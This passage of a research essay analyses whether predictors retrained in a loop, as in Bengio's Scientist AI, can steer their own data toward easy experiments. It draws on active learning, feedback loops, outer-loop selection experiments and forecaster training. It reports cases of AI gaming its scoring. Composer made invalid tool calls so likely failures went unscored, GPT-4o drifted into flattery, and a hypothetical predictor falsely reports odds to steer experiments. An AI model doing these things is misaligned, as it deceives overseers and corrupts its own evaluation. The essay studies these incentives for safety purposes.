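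The concession about 0 matters for a retraining loop because a predictor can make its own data more predictable by pushing the point back towards 0. Away from 0, doing so gives it an expected loss of 0.562 nats per step, compared with 0.693 if it forecasts 1/2 and leaves the walk fair. The mirror test doesn't rule this out, since a predictable walk is just as predictable in reverse. Some other symmetry might, but the example doesn't provide one.

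The two assays are an even harder case for the definition. Simply swapping A and B isn't an allowed relabelling, because their past results already show that they succeed at different rates, so a preference for running A isn't a preference between equivalent futures. Only the informal rule about what the training code may contain can protect against that preference, and the paper says that the exact relationship between the rule and the definition still needs work. It also says the formal property is hard to test from a model's behaviour, so auditors would need to see how developers trained the model.

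### One clean run and a chain of runs

All of these requirements apply to a single training run, so results people observe after deployment can still enter the dataset for a later one. In the causal model of Bengio and colleagues, a predictor's deployed answers cannot influence observations already in its own dataset, but they may influence later observations.

Suppose a laboratory trains a predictor in January, uses it to choose February's experiments, and trains a new predictor in March on the enlarged dataset. Both training runs can follow every rule. By March, February's results are past data, which the invariance test holds fixed. Each run can therefore pass the test however the experiments were selected, even if the selector always picked the most predictable one available.

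The chain as a whole can't pass the test either, because the sequence of runs can fail to be invariant even when each run is. February's results come after January's predictor is trained, so a relabelling that swaps a success and a failure in February leaves that predictor unchanged but changes what March's predictor learns. This isn't a defect, since a predictor that ignored new results would be useless.

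Retraining still adds no push toward easier experiments, however many runs there are, because no update in either run compares the data that two different predictors would have brought about. This guarantee about the updates would fail if developers compared models across runs by their later error, and it does not limit how much earlier predictions shape later data.

The starting weights can also connect the runs. The safety argument depends on each predictor starting from a random initialisation, which is very unlikely to contain a coordinated plan. A laboratory that retrains every month might save money by continuing from last month's weights instead. For example, if a fresh training run has a 5% chance of being wrongly certain about each of 1,000 assays with no data, and the laboratory tests every assay that looks uncertain, about 50 go untested in the first month. A fresh start in the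 second month would leave only two or three of those untested, provided the errors are independent between runs. If the laboratory keeps the old weights, it may go on skipping all 50, because no new result corrects the predictor's errors about them. This can happen even though no update rewarded the predictor for avoiding those assays.

The paper makes several assumptions about where the data come from:

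- The dataset is informative, meaning that as it grows it eventually reveals as much about the true causes of things as all observable facts could.
- Nobody has constructed the data so that the resulting posterior will cause a particular effect when people use it. Bengio and colleagues think this would be hard to do deliberately and very unlikely to happen by accident.
- The prior and the dataset serve only as evidence, and the process that produces them is neutral.

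A retraining loop makes the first and third of these assumptions less likely to hold. If the selector never runs assay B, the data may never become informative about B, so the loop itself can break the assumption that they will. The selection process isn't adversarial, but it isn't neutral either, because it depends systematically on what earlier predictors reported. The claim that harmful selection is unlikely to happen by accident seems right when the harm requires many coordinated errors. It is much less convincing for a drift toward one kind of experiment, which requires no coordination.

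The analysis by Bengio and colleagues excludes attacks through data selection and deliberate engineering of the data-collection process to steer deployment. It also leaves open whether the safety properties hold when several of their predictors interact, as successive predictors that choose each other's data seem to do. Their theorem bounding the chance of a dangerous predictor applies to a single run.

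The paper's introduction states the rule more broadly than its detailed requirements do. According to the introduction, training avoids any feedback loop in which a model's deployed outputs generate training gradients and "deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors". Read strictly, this could exclude a laboratory that uses January's predictions to choose the data for March. The later sections permit this practice, as long as the results arrive as ordinary observations.

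A laboratory could close the gap by adding to later datasets only experiments that it chose without looking at any predictor's output. If predictions also don't affect the experiments' results, no predictor can influence its successors' training data. This is the counterfactual oracle's erasure rule, with the same loss of training data. A compromise that keeps more data would be to train on all other rounds and reserve the erased ones for testing. That would give a reliable measure of error, but earlier predictions would still shape the training data.

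### Criticism of the Scientist AI

Some readers of the 2025 version of the proposal worried that a predictor with no feedback from the outside world would become less accurate over time. Adding new data to the training set addresses this, but it also lets the predictor's earlier outputs influence its training. To keep the predictor up to date and its past outputs entirely out of its data, developers have to pay for experiments chosen without regard to its advice.

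*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the proposal neglects the consequences of success and would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. It also gives practical and theoretical reasons to expect the method to fall short, and questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The last objection is weaker against the 2026 design, whose predictor explicitly forecasts the effects of its own deployed answers. The practical objections are harder to settle because the 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves empirical validation to future work.

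In his introduction to an interview with Bengio, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reports the objection that the design may arrive too late to matter, given how fast and expensive frontier AI has become. He says the biggest practical objection used to be that customers want agents, but Bengio now believes the same predictor can be the core of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

Another critic doubts that calling a system a predictor shows much about whether it is an agent. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player when someone plays its highest-rated move. Fornasiere and colleagues say that their system would never seek an experiment to decide between two theories that fit the data equally well, and would instead average over both. But in a laboratory, a selector would use that average to choose the next experiment.

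## How the loop can narrow its data with no incentive at all

A retraining loop can narrow its data even if no update, score or choice of checkpoint rewards the predictor for narrowing it. This only requires that the selector relies on the predictor's current estimates and that the laboratory gets results only from experiments it runs. A wrong estimate can then keep the laboratory from running the experiment that would correct it.

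### An active learner that misses a pocket of data

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example with points along a line. The learner has to choose a single threshold and label everything to the right of it positive. From left to right, the points form four groups:

- 45% of the points, all negative
- 5%, all positive (the pocket)
- 5%, negative in the left half and positive in the right half (the central group)
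- 45%, all positive

The best threshold is at the left edge of the pocket. It misclassifies only the negative half of the central group, an error of 2.5%.

The learner starts with the labels of a few random points. It then repeatedly requests the label of the point closest to its current threshold, where it is least certain. If the starting points all come from the two large groups, the first threshold falls inside the central group, and so does every later query. The learner converges on a threshold in the middle of that group and mislabels the whole pocket, for an error of 5%. Requesting more labels doesn't help, because none of them come from the pocket. A random starting sample of ten points misses the pocket 60% of the time, and a sample of twenty misses it 36% of the time.

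The learner requests labels where it is least certain, so a preference for easy data can't explain this failure. It doesn't request labels in the pocket because it is certain of its predictions there, even though they are wrong.

Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy groups the points into clusters before requesting any labels. The learner requests labels for random points in each cluster, splits mixed clusters, and moves on from a cluster only once random draws suggest that its labels are nearly all the same. The learner's confidence about a region then comes from results in that region. The method can still waste labels. Suppose half the points are in a cluster with 5% minority labels and the other half are in a cluster with 50%. The learner requests ten times as many labels in the evenly mixed cluster, even if no further split could improve it, which is like running assay B forever because its results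 are noisy.

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) proves that a learner converges on the best available classifier if every point keeps some minimum chance of being queried and training corrects for those chances.

Sometimes a loop can detect from its own data that its models are wrong. Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, tested a program that chooses experiments to distinguish between the models in a library. In three simulated drug studies where the library didn't contain the true model, the program first settled on a wrong one, then withdrew its answer once a check against the data made the misfit clear. In an audit of 40 positive claims from A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, the same check flagged all four that later analysis found inconclusive and four of the 36 that the analysis confirmed. But the check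 compares models with results the loop has already collected, so it couldn't find an error like the one about the pocket.

### Reinforcement by counting

A selector can also narrow the data if it doesn't separate how often something happens from how often someone looked for it. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model a program that sends a police officer to one of two areas as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in one area and black balls for crimes recorded in the other. Each day, the program draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

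Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour and the officer happens to find a crime in the red area on the first day. The urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of returning to the red area is 67%. If the officer finds another crime there, the chance rises to 75%, even though the program still has no data from the black area.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the red share of the urn eventually settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every value between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so one city in five would end up sending more than 90% of its patrols to one of two identical areas. Starting with more balls makes the final share vary less. With seven red and three black balls at the start, the final red share averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

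*Predictors as Agents*, an online post, describes similar behaviour in a predictor whose outputs can bring about either of two self-fulfilling outcomes. Its author first argued that the predictor would steer toward the outcome that was easier to predict, but later retracted this. If the predictor gives the two outcomes probabilities of 70% and 30%, the resulting data will also be split 70/30, and training will only reproduce that split. The shares may drift, but the drift doesn't favour the easier outcome.

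When the rates differ, the share of balls in the colour with the higher rate eventually approaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two areas with crime rates of 10% and 11%, where the program ends up sending every patrol to the second area. But this would take extremely long. Starting from ten balls of each colour and ignoring chance, the urn would need over 300 billion balls before the second area got 90% of the patrols. Over any realistic period, early luck matters much more than such a small difference in rates.

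Larger differences take effect sooner. Suppose a laboratory runs assays A and B in proportion to their recorded successes, starting with ten each. A succeeds 95% of the time and B 60%. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the recorded successes, then, ignoring chance,

$$\frac{n_B}{10}=\left(\frac{n_A}{10}\right)^{0.6/0.95}.$$

The table shows what happens as the laboratory keeps running experiments. The predictor reports both success rates correctly throughout.

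| Runs so far | Chance that the next run is A | Expected log loss on the next run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.436 |
| 100 | 67% | 0.355 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.279 |
| 4,800 | 90% | 0.246 |

The loss falls by over 40%, as it would if a predictor had steered the laboratory from an even split to running A nine times in ten. Here, though, the selector runs A again because A has a longer list of successes, and the predictor has done nothing to influence the selector.

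Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding records in proportion to how often the officer visits an area. If the officer goes to the red area 90% of the time, the program discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the black area. In the laboratory, this would bring A's share to 61%, which matches the ratio of the success rates. However, the correction is wasteful because it keeps only 18% of the records at a 90/10 split.

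Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations based on data from Oakland, California, in which old records gradually expired. Given the simulated crime rates, the busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the uncorrected urn moved toward sending every patrol there. Patrol shares from PredPol, a commercial policing program, varied widely between runs. With the correction, both stayed close to the right share. Including crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the officer goes, reduced the error but didn't remove it. The correction assumes that officers find crimes in proportion to the true rate, which the researchers say may well be false.

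Some newer systems count past attempts against an option instead of in its favour. *Pro² Agent* (2026) presents a program for automated AI research that divides each hypothesis's score by one plus the number of earlier attempts at the same problem. A hypothesis that scores 0.9 on a problem with eight past attempts therefore ranks equally with one that scores 0.1 on an untried problem.

### How one unlucky result can end an option

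A greedy selector always runs whichever experiment currently looks best. One unlucky result can be enough to get it stuck, even if it doesn't treat counts as rates.

For assay C from the earlier example, the predictor assigns a 75% probability to a success rate of 0.9 and a 25% probability to a success rate of 0.1, so its overall probability of success is 0.7. The predictor already correctly estimates assay B's success rate at 0.6. The laboratory wants successes and has to choose between B and C, so the greedy selector runs C.

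Suppose C's true success rate is 0.9, so it fails on the first run one time in ten. That failure lowers the predictor's estimate of C's success rate to 0.3, and the selector switches to B. Results on B carry no information about C, so the estimate stays at 0.3 and the laboratory never runs C again. The predictor is then performatively stable, because retraining on the new data gives the same predictor.

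If the first run succeeds, C can still be dropped after later failures. A success and a failure cancel out exactly in this example, so the selector abandons C as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. The probability that this ever happens is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}=\frac19 .$$

So about one laboratory in nine gives up the better assay for good, even though its predictor updates correctly on every result it sees.

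Overestimates don't last in the same way. If C's true rate were 0.1, an early success might keep the selector on it for a while, but further runs would soon bring the estimate down. Because greedy selection corrects overestimates but not underestimates, it also biases the average of the recorded results.

A little randomness in choosing the assay helps the laboratory recover from an unlucky first result. If it ran the less promising assay one time in ten, C would look better than B again after an average of about 12 rounds.

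AI research agents also tend to commit to an approach before exploring enough, as they often did in pilot runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The researchers then made them wait 48 hours before starting to write a paper, unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. The agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. The case studies don't show whether early bad results caused this or the agents just favored their first ideas.

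### Whether training noise favours predictable data

Training software usually estimates each update from a small random batch of examples, so the updates vary by chance. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *SGD's Bias*, another online post, argues that parameters drift toward regions where the updates vary less. It compares the parameters to a grain of pollen in unevenly heated water. Molecules jostle the grain less where the water is cooler, so it takes longer to leave and spends more time there.

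Predictable data produce smaller random updates. If the predictor stores the log odds of success for each assay, the variance of the gradient from a single result is $p(1-p)$ when the estimate is correct, which is 0.048 for A and 0.24 for B. One could therefore argue that training noise favours parameters that lead the selector to choose A.

This is a conjecture. The derivation in the post assumes that the data don't depend on the parameters, and its author says there is little theory or evidence about what the drift favours. The closest result is in *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which shows for one simple model that noise whose size depends on the parameters favours solutions where the noise is smaller, but it also assumes fixed data. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that the effect is general. In its experiments on images and text, where training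 used each example only once, the extra noise from small batches did not improve the solutions the models reached.

*Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) covers data that depend on the model. It proves that SGD settles near a stable point, with an error that grows with the variance of the gradient and with how strongly the data respond to the model. But the theorem gives only the size of the error and no reason to think the error moves the model toward predictable data.

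Noise can trap a predictor in a simpler way. Suppose the selector always runs the assay with the higher predicted entropy, the report for A stays at 0.95, and each result on B moves the report for B 30% of the way toward 1 or 0. Starting from 0.6, six successes in a row push the report for B just above 0.95. The selector then switches to A, and the report for B stops changing. Any given six runs have a 4.7% chance of all succeeding. With 5% steps, the switch would take 41 successes in a row, which has less than a one-in-a-billion chance. Smaller training steps therefore make this lock-in much less likely.

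### Evidence from 2026

Narrowing by chance alone is easiest to see in models that learn from their own outputs. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained a series of simple word-sequence models, each on 30,000 words and punctuation marks generated by the one before. In the series that began with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, only 20% of the original rare words remained in the training text after twelve generations. A calculation that treats each generation as a random draw from the last one's word frequencies predicts the same 20%, with no parameter fitted to the data. A word that appears once in 30,000 has a 37% chance of missing the next draw, and if it does, it can't come back. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a loop with no real data eventually produces only one outcome.

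Filtering the outputs can make the loss of rare words far worse. Le retrained a small pretrained language model for ten generations and compared several rules for choosing its training text. Without a filter, the text kept 59% of its rare words. Keeping a random half of the model's outputs left 57%, but keeping the half to which the model assigned the highest probability left 5%. All the runs used the same training method, so the difference came from the selection rule.

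These experiments only partly apply to a laboratory, because it trains its predictor on real results and usually keeps the old ones. In the word-sequence models, keeping all past data entirely prevented the loss of rare words. But keeping old data can't supply results from experiments the laboratory never ran.

Loops with real experiments can narrow too. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, studied loops in which a language model edits the code for an AI system, runs it, and keeps the edit if a score improves. Over 500 rounds on four tasks, the edits still looked as varied as before, but the number of distinct ideas behind them fell by 50% to 70%. By round 300, the improvement in the score was 2.0 to 2.6 times the improvement on separate tests. On the task they examined most closely, the ideas narrowed with all three language models they tried and with two editing programs.

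He and colleagues attribute this to the models' existing habit of proposing certain kinds of edit, such as changes to the learning rate. The rule for keeping edits then reinforces that habit. They didn't retrain the language models, so the models can't have learned to prefer predictable experiments through weight updates. However, the loop did reward higher scores, so it still had an incentive.

He and colleagues reduced the narrowing by making the loop give more weight to neglected kinds of edit and reject ideas too similar to recent ones. The number of distinct ideas then fell by 28% instead of 68%, and the share of the improvement that carried over to separate tests rose from 44% to 71%. Making the language model's outputs more random had little effect.

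Some of the narrowness may be there before any loop begins. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 219,655 research ideas from AI agents with human papers in the same research areas. Variety, measured as the average distance between ideas in a numerical representation of their meaning, was 0.554 for the agents and 0.599 for the human papers. The agents had been told to produce novel ideas, and none of them learned from earlier results. A laboratory therefore needs to measure how varied its proposals are before the first round, or it may blame the loop for narrowness that was already there.

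### Telling drift from a learned preference

Suppose a laboratory's data have shifted toward assay A. The shift could be drift, caused by chance, honest errors and the selector's own rule, or it could come from a predictor that has learned to favour predictable data. Replacing the selector can help distinguish these explanations, but only if the replacement is the right kind. The table shows the results expected from three tests under each explanation.

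| Test | Drift | Learned preference |
|---|---|---|
| Choose experiments at random | The shift stops | The shift stops |
| Switch from a selector that favours likely successes to one that favours uncertain results | The data move toward B | The data stay with A, because the predictor makes B look certain |
| Ask the same question but describe a different selector | The report stays the same | The report changes to suit the selector |

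Choosing at random shows whether the shift depends on the selector, but not why the predictor's reports had the effect they did. Reversing the selector's rule is more informative. A predictor with honest, accurate reports will give B a 60% chance of success under either rule, so the new selector will choose B. A predictor that favours easy data would have to change its report for B to something like 96% to keep the laboratory on A. This test works only if the predictor can learn about the new rule, for instance from a description in its input.

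A false report of 0.96 for B isn't enough to show that the predictor has a preference. When the selector favours uncertain results, an accidental report of 0.96 also goes uncorrected, whereas an accidental report of 0.5 leads to more runs of B, which soon correct it. The remaining errors will therefore look as if the predictor had chosen them to avoid B.

To deal with this, the laboratory can repeat the loop from different random starts and compare the results with simulations of an honest predictor under the same selector. In the greedy example, an honest predictor loses assay C in one run out of nine. If the real loop lost it in half of 50 runs, chance would be a very poor explanation. Researchers would still have to rule out a shared flaw in the predictors, such as a starting estimate for C that was too low. To do so, they could run C many times, add the results to the training data and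 restart the loop. An honest error should then disappear, but a predictor with a learned preference could keep misreporting C even after being trained on the correct results.

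## Whether outer loops of selection pass the incentive on

The ordinary gradient leaves out the effect of predictions on later data, so it doesn't directly explain why a predictor would learn to prefer easy experiments. One possible source of such a preference is an outer loop, meaning any process that compares, keeps or tunes whole trained models by their later performance. An outer loop can favor a model that has made its own data easier without using a formula for how predictions influence data, because it selects on scores and that model gets a better score.

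Krueger and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020. They tested it with "unit tests", problems so simple that any learner with access to the incentive should end up pursuing it.

### A prediction that makes the next one easier

In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, X and Y, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. X has a variance of 1. Y is exactly zero if the learner's previous prediction for X was above 0.5, and otherwise has a variance of $\sigma^2$.

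Predicting just over 0.5 for X adds $0.5^2=0.25$ to the expected loss at every step. From the next step on, it also removes the variance of Y. The expected loss per step is then

$$1+\sigma^2\ \text{ for honest predictions,}\qquad 1+0.25\ \text{ for the false one,}$$

so the false prediction pays once $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.25. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, for example, the learner's loss rises from 2 to 2.25 on the first step and then stays at 1.25. In a laboratory, a false report that stops assay B from running is even cheaper, because nobody scores it.

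Stochastic gradient descent takes each pair of numbers as given and pulls the prediction for X back toward zero. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, the method from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), which trains many learners in parallel. After each interval of $T$ steps, the version they used replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies from the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate. The copies include the learners' parameters, so the outer loop can directly spread a prediction above 0.5. A method that tuned only hyperparameters could only make such a prediction more likely.

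The learners often kept the prediction for X above 0.5 under population-based training with a large population, but almost never did without the outer loop, even though the loss function was the same.

A short calculation suggests how selection can overcome the gradient. Noise in training makes the prediction for X wander. At a learning rate of 0.01, the prediction has a standard deviation of only 0.10 and practically never passes 0.5, but at a rate of 0.3 it is above 0.5 about 22% of the time. The gradient then pulls it back. At the 0.01 rate, ignoring further noise, a prediction of 0.6 takes about ten steps to fall below 0.5. An outer loop that acts within those steps can copy the learner while it still benefits. This fits the tests by Krueger and colleagues, in which shorter intervals between outer-loop steps led to more failures. Larger populations also led to more failures, which they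 attribute to the greater chance of an exceptional learner for the outer loop to copy.

### The prisoner's dilemma test

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows the reward at each step.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

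Defecting always gains half a point now and costs a full point on the next step, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, and counted only the immediate reward, so the agents should defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test because it is giving up reward now for an easier situation later, an incentive the training was meant to hide.

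Agents without an outer loop passed the test. Agents with population-based training often failed it by cooperating if the population was large and the intervals short. To find out whether copying was essential, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised the total reward over the last $T$ steps. The agents again learned to cooperate, but only when $T$ was greater than 1. So an outer loop can pass the incentive on without copying between learners, if its optimiser is strong enough and its score covers both the sacrifice and the benefit.

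### When the score covers a single step

Population-based training also produced cooperation at $T=1$, where the score covers only one step and defecting always earns more. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's current move and its current situation. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to be in the better row of the table.

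They give an example with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One starts to defect and earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. On the next step, the original defector earns −0.5, while the new copy earns 0.5 because the agent it replaced had just cooperated. The copy's advantage also lasts only one step. If the example continues under the same rules, both defectors then score below the three cooperators, and the outer loop has replaced both by the end of the fifth round.

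To test the correlation on its own, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with no outer loop. A Q-learning agent averages the rewards that followed each move and usually picks the move with the higher average. If both situations were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But defecting averages about −0.5 for an agent that has mostly been defecting, and cooperating averages close to 0 for one that has mostly been cooperating. When the two averages come from such different periods, cooperation can look as good as defection.

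In three of the five runs shown in detail, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Across 30 runs, ten failed in this way. The failures depended on an artificial start, in which the agent had one false memory of a bad result from defecting and began in the cooperative state. Without that start, the agents always learned to defect. The correlation can therefore sustain cooperation, but much less reliably than a score that covers several steps.

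A laboratory can't rely on a short scoring period for protection, though. Suppose it lets each candidate predictor guide the experiments for a month and then scores only the last day. That day's experiments still depend on what the candidate reported earlier in the month, so a candidate that steered the laboratory toward assay A would score better.

### The recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article the current user will click, and its prediction determines which article goes at the top. Showing a user an article increases that type of user's interest in similar articles. Users who like the top article become more likely to return, so the mix of users also changes.

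They ran 20 trials with and without population-based training as the outer loop, using 20 recommenders, an interval of ten steps and accuracy as the score. Accuracy rose faster with the outer loop. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. At accuracies above 60%, recommenders with the outer loop had caused more change than equally accurate ones without it, but at low accuracies they had caused less.

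This is weaker evidence than the unit tests. The simulation makes users change under any training method, and the audience usually collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Comparing recommenders of equal accuracy doesn't fully isolate the incentive, because a narrower audience is easier to predict. The results also depended on the settings, for instance on the mix of users changing faster than the users' interests did.

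### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, a remedy that trains $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If $N$ is larger than the number of steps between outer-loop updates, no learner returns to the same copy before the next update. A learner that makes its environment easier therefore raises the score of the rival that arrives next.

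In the unit tests, swapping brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level of plain training. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Every Q-learning run passed. Swapping failed in the recommender simulation, where it had no clear effect on how much users changed under population-based training and mostly slowed learning without the outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit that environment because once its copies have diverged, the best predictions in one copy are no longer the best in another.

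Swapping may work better in a laboratory where predictions affect only the choice of experiment, since assay B succeeds 60% of the time whoever chose it. In the earlier example, a predictor that falsely reports 0.96 for B scores better than an honest one because the selector then runs A instead of B. If the laboratory swaps the experiments, so that each predictor is scored on the one the other's report selected, the honest predictor's expected loss is 0.199 nats and the dishonest one's is 1.312.

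### Which everyday practices are outer loops

Most of the comparisons developers routinely make between trained models use fixed data, so they can't reward steering. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied population-based training to groups of eight language models. A model could copy another's weights if it fell far enough behind on a validation set. The method beat eight independent runs with the same computing budget on all four benchmarks. Like the method that failed the unit tests, it spreads the weights of successful models, but no model's answers can change the validation questions.

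Xu and colleagues note that population-based training has had little use in this stage of language-model training, where researchers usually tune hyperparameters over consecutive runs. This tuning is also an outer loop, and it becomes risky if each run is scored on new data that its own model helped select. Tuning passes on less than copying does because each new run inherits only settings, but this protection is lost if the run also starts from the previous winner's weights.

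Automation can make these choices very frequent. VentureBeat described a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a training script, runs it for about five minutes and keeps the edit if validation loss falls. The agent completed 126 experiments in one night and later about 700 changes in two days. A laboratory that used such a program to minimise loss on newly collected results would break Bengio and colleagues' rule against choosing checkpoints by the consequences of their answers. However, the supply of new results would limit how many informative comparisons the program could make, and this limit would be tighter for a laboratory testing real samples than for one using a simulator.

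People also choose models by what happens after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more flattering. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update partly for that reason and began rolling it back three days later. The episode shows that a developer can let a score from deployment override doubts about behaviour, though it doesn't show that the model changed its users to make them easier to please. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in about a year, so selection at that level was slow.

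The coding assistant Composer is a closer parallel to the retraining loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. At first the developers discarded any interaction in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so that those failures never counted against it. The developers stopped this by counting invalid calls as bad results. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written.

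In both cases, training taught a deployed model to avoid being scored on tasks it was likely to fail. The model learned this from a reward on each interaction rather than from selection among finished models, and it only had to influence whether the current task counted. Learning to steer next month's experiments is harder because the benefit comes later and depends on a selector. Still, the example is strong evidence that such incentives also exist outside toy problems.

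Sometimes developers want a model to be selective. An earlier Cursor code-completion model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions per opportunity rose by only about 1%. This is an improvement for users, who see fewer bad suggestions. But a success rate measured only on cases the model chose can rise a lot while the number of successes hardly changes.

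### Continual learning and inherited weights

In continual learning, a model's weights keep changing while people use it. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers usually freeze a model before evaluating and releasing it, and continual learning at scale in frontier models was still some way off as of January 2026. Composer's five-hour cycle comes fairly close to continual learning, although its developers still test each version before releasing it.

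More frequent updates don't restore the missing gradient term. Continual learning matters here mainly because each version inherits the weights of the previous one, so small effects of selection can add up.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* about whether a model's traits pass to its successors. They gave language models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's outputs. When every cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In one setting where the models wrote free-form documents, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials.

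The result was different with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's responses as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. Traits reliably grew when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, but mostly did not when each restarted from the original model. The models in these experiments were not scored on prediction error and could not choose data, so the results are not direct evidence about steering. They do suggest that restarting from fresh weights would stop many small changes from accumulating.

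### Reinforcement learning on resolved forecasts

Reinforcement learning mostly can't restore the incentive in current designs for training forecasters, because the questions are fixed, although it can pass on effects that an ordinary gradient leaves out. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and in a later experiment added 100,000 generated ones. The model saw each question once, in date order, and its reward was the negative squared error of its forecast. The forecast couldn't change the outcome or the next question.

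Many systems add another safeguard, perhaps unintentionally. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model makes four attempts at each question, and the reward for each attempt is its log score minus the average score of the four. An easy question raises all four scores equally, so the model gets no credit for being given an easy question.

Details of the reward can still produce false forecasts. The standard version of GRPO, a popular method, also divides by the spread of the scores within each group. Suppose assay B succeeds 60% of the time, and a model makes two attempts at forecasting it, reporting 0.6 and 0.96. After dividing, the better attempt gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, however large the gap between their scores. The report of 0.96 is closer to the result whenever B succeeds, so its average reward is +0.2, while the honest report of 0.6 averages −0.2.

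Turtel and colleagues observed this kind of overconfidence. In runs without other safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale with the standard method, compared with 7.9% when they left out the division. In a retraining loop whose selector favours uncertain experiments, a predictor trained with the standard method could steer the laboratory away from B without being rewarded for it.

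Newer systems give forecasters more control over what they learn. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained an agent that searches the web and reads pages before forecasting. Its reward, based on squared error, shapes which evidence it gathers. Training reduced its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt and improved its calibration by 30–40%. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends this kind of training to several dates for the same event. In both systems the agent can choose its evidence but not the event that determines its score.

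If an agent chose its own experiments, training would reward steering directly, even without an outer loop. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at a task, and its reports lead the laboratory to run A after two of them and B after the other two. With accurate forecasts of the chosen assay, the expected squared error is 0.0475 on A and 0.24 on B. Subtracting the group average no longer removes this difference in difficulty, so the attempts that led to A get an average advantage of 0.096.

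### How much a few comparisons can do

A laboratory that picks the best of four models each month applies far less selection than one that runs an outer step every few updates on a population of 1,000 learners. Whether the first laboratory can ignore the effect depends on how much its candidate models differ and on what the next generation inherits.

Suppose the candidates are equally accurate but lead the laboratory to run A in different shares of its experiments, averaging 50%. Each candidate guides 100 experiments, and the laboratory keeps the one with the lowest average loss. The expected increase in A's share is roughly

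$$\Delta = i\,\rho\,s ,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the share among candidates and $\rho$ is the correlation between a candidate's share and its score. The factor $i$ is how far the best of the group lies above average, about 1.03 standard deviations for four candidates and 3.24 for 1,000. The table gives the increase in percentage points. The last column assumes that each new group inherits the winner's tendency in full and varies around it by the same amount.

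| Spread among candidates | Best of 4, once | Best of 1,000, once | Best of 4, twelve times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 points | 2.1 | 6.6 | 24 |

A single choice among four models changes A's share very little. Twelve choices could move it from 50% to about 74% if the candidates vary a lot and pass their tendencies on. If every month's candidates start from fresh weights, the increase doesn't accumulate through the weights. Choosing among 250 times as many candidates roughly triples the effect of one choice, so inheritance and repetition matter more than the number of candidates.

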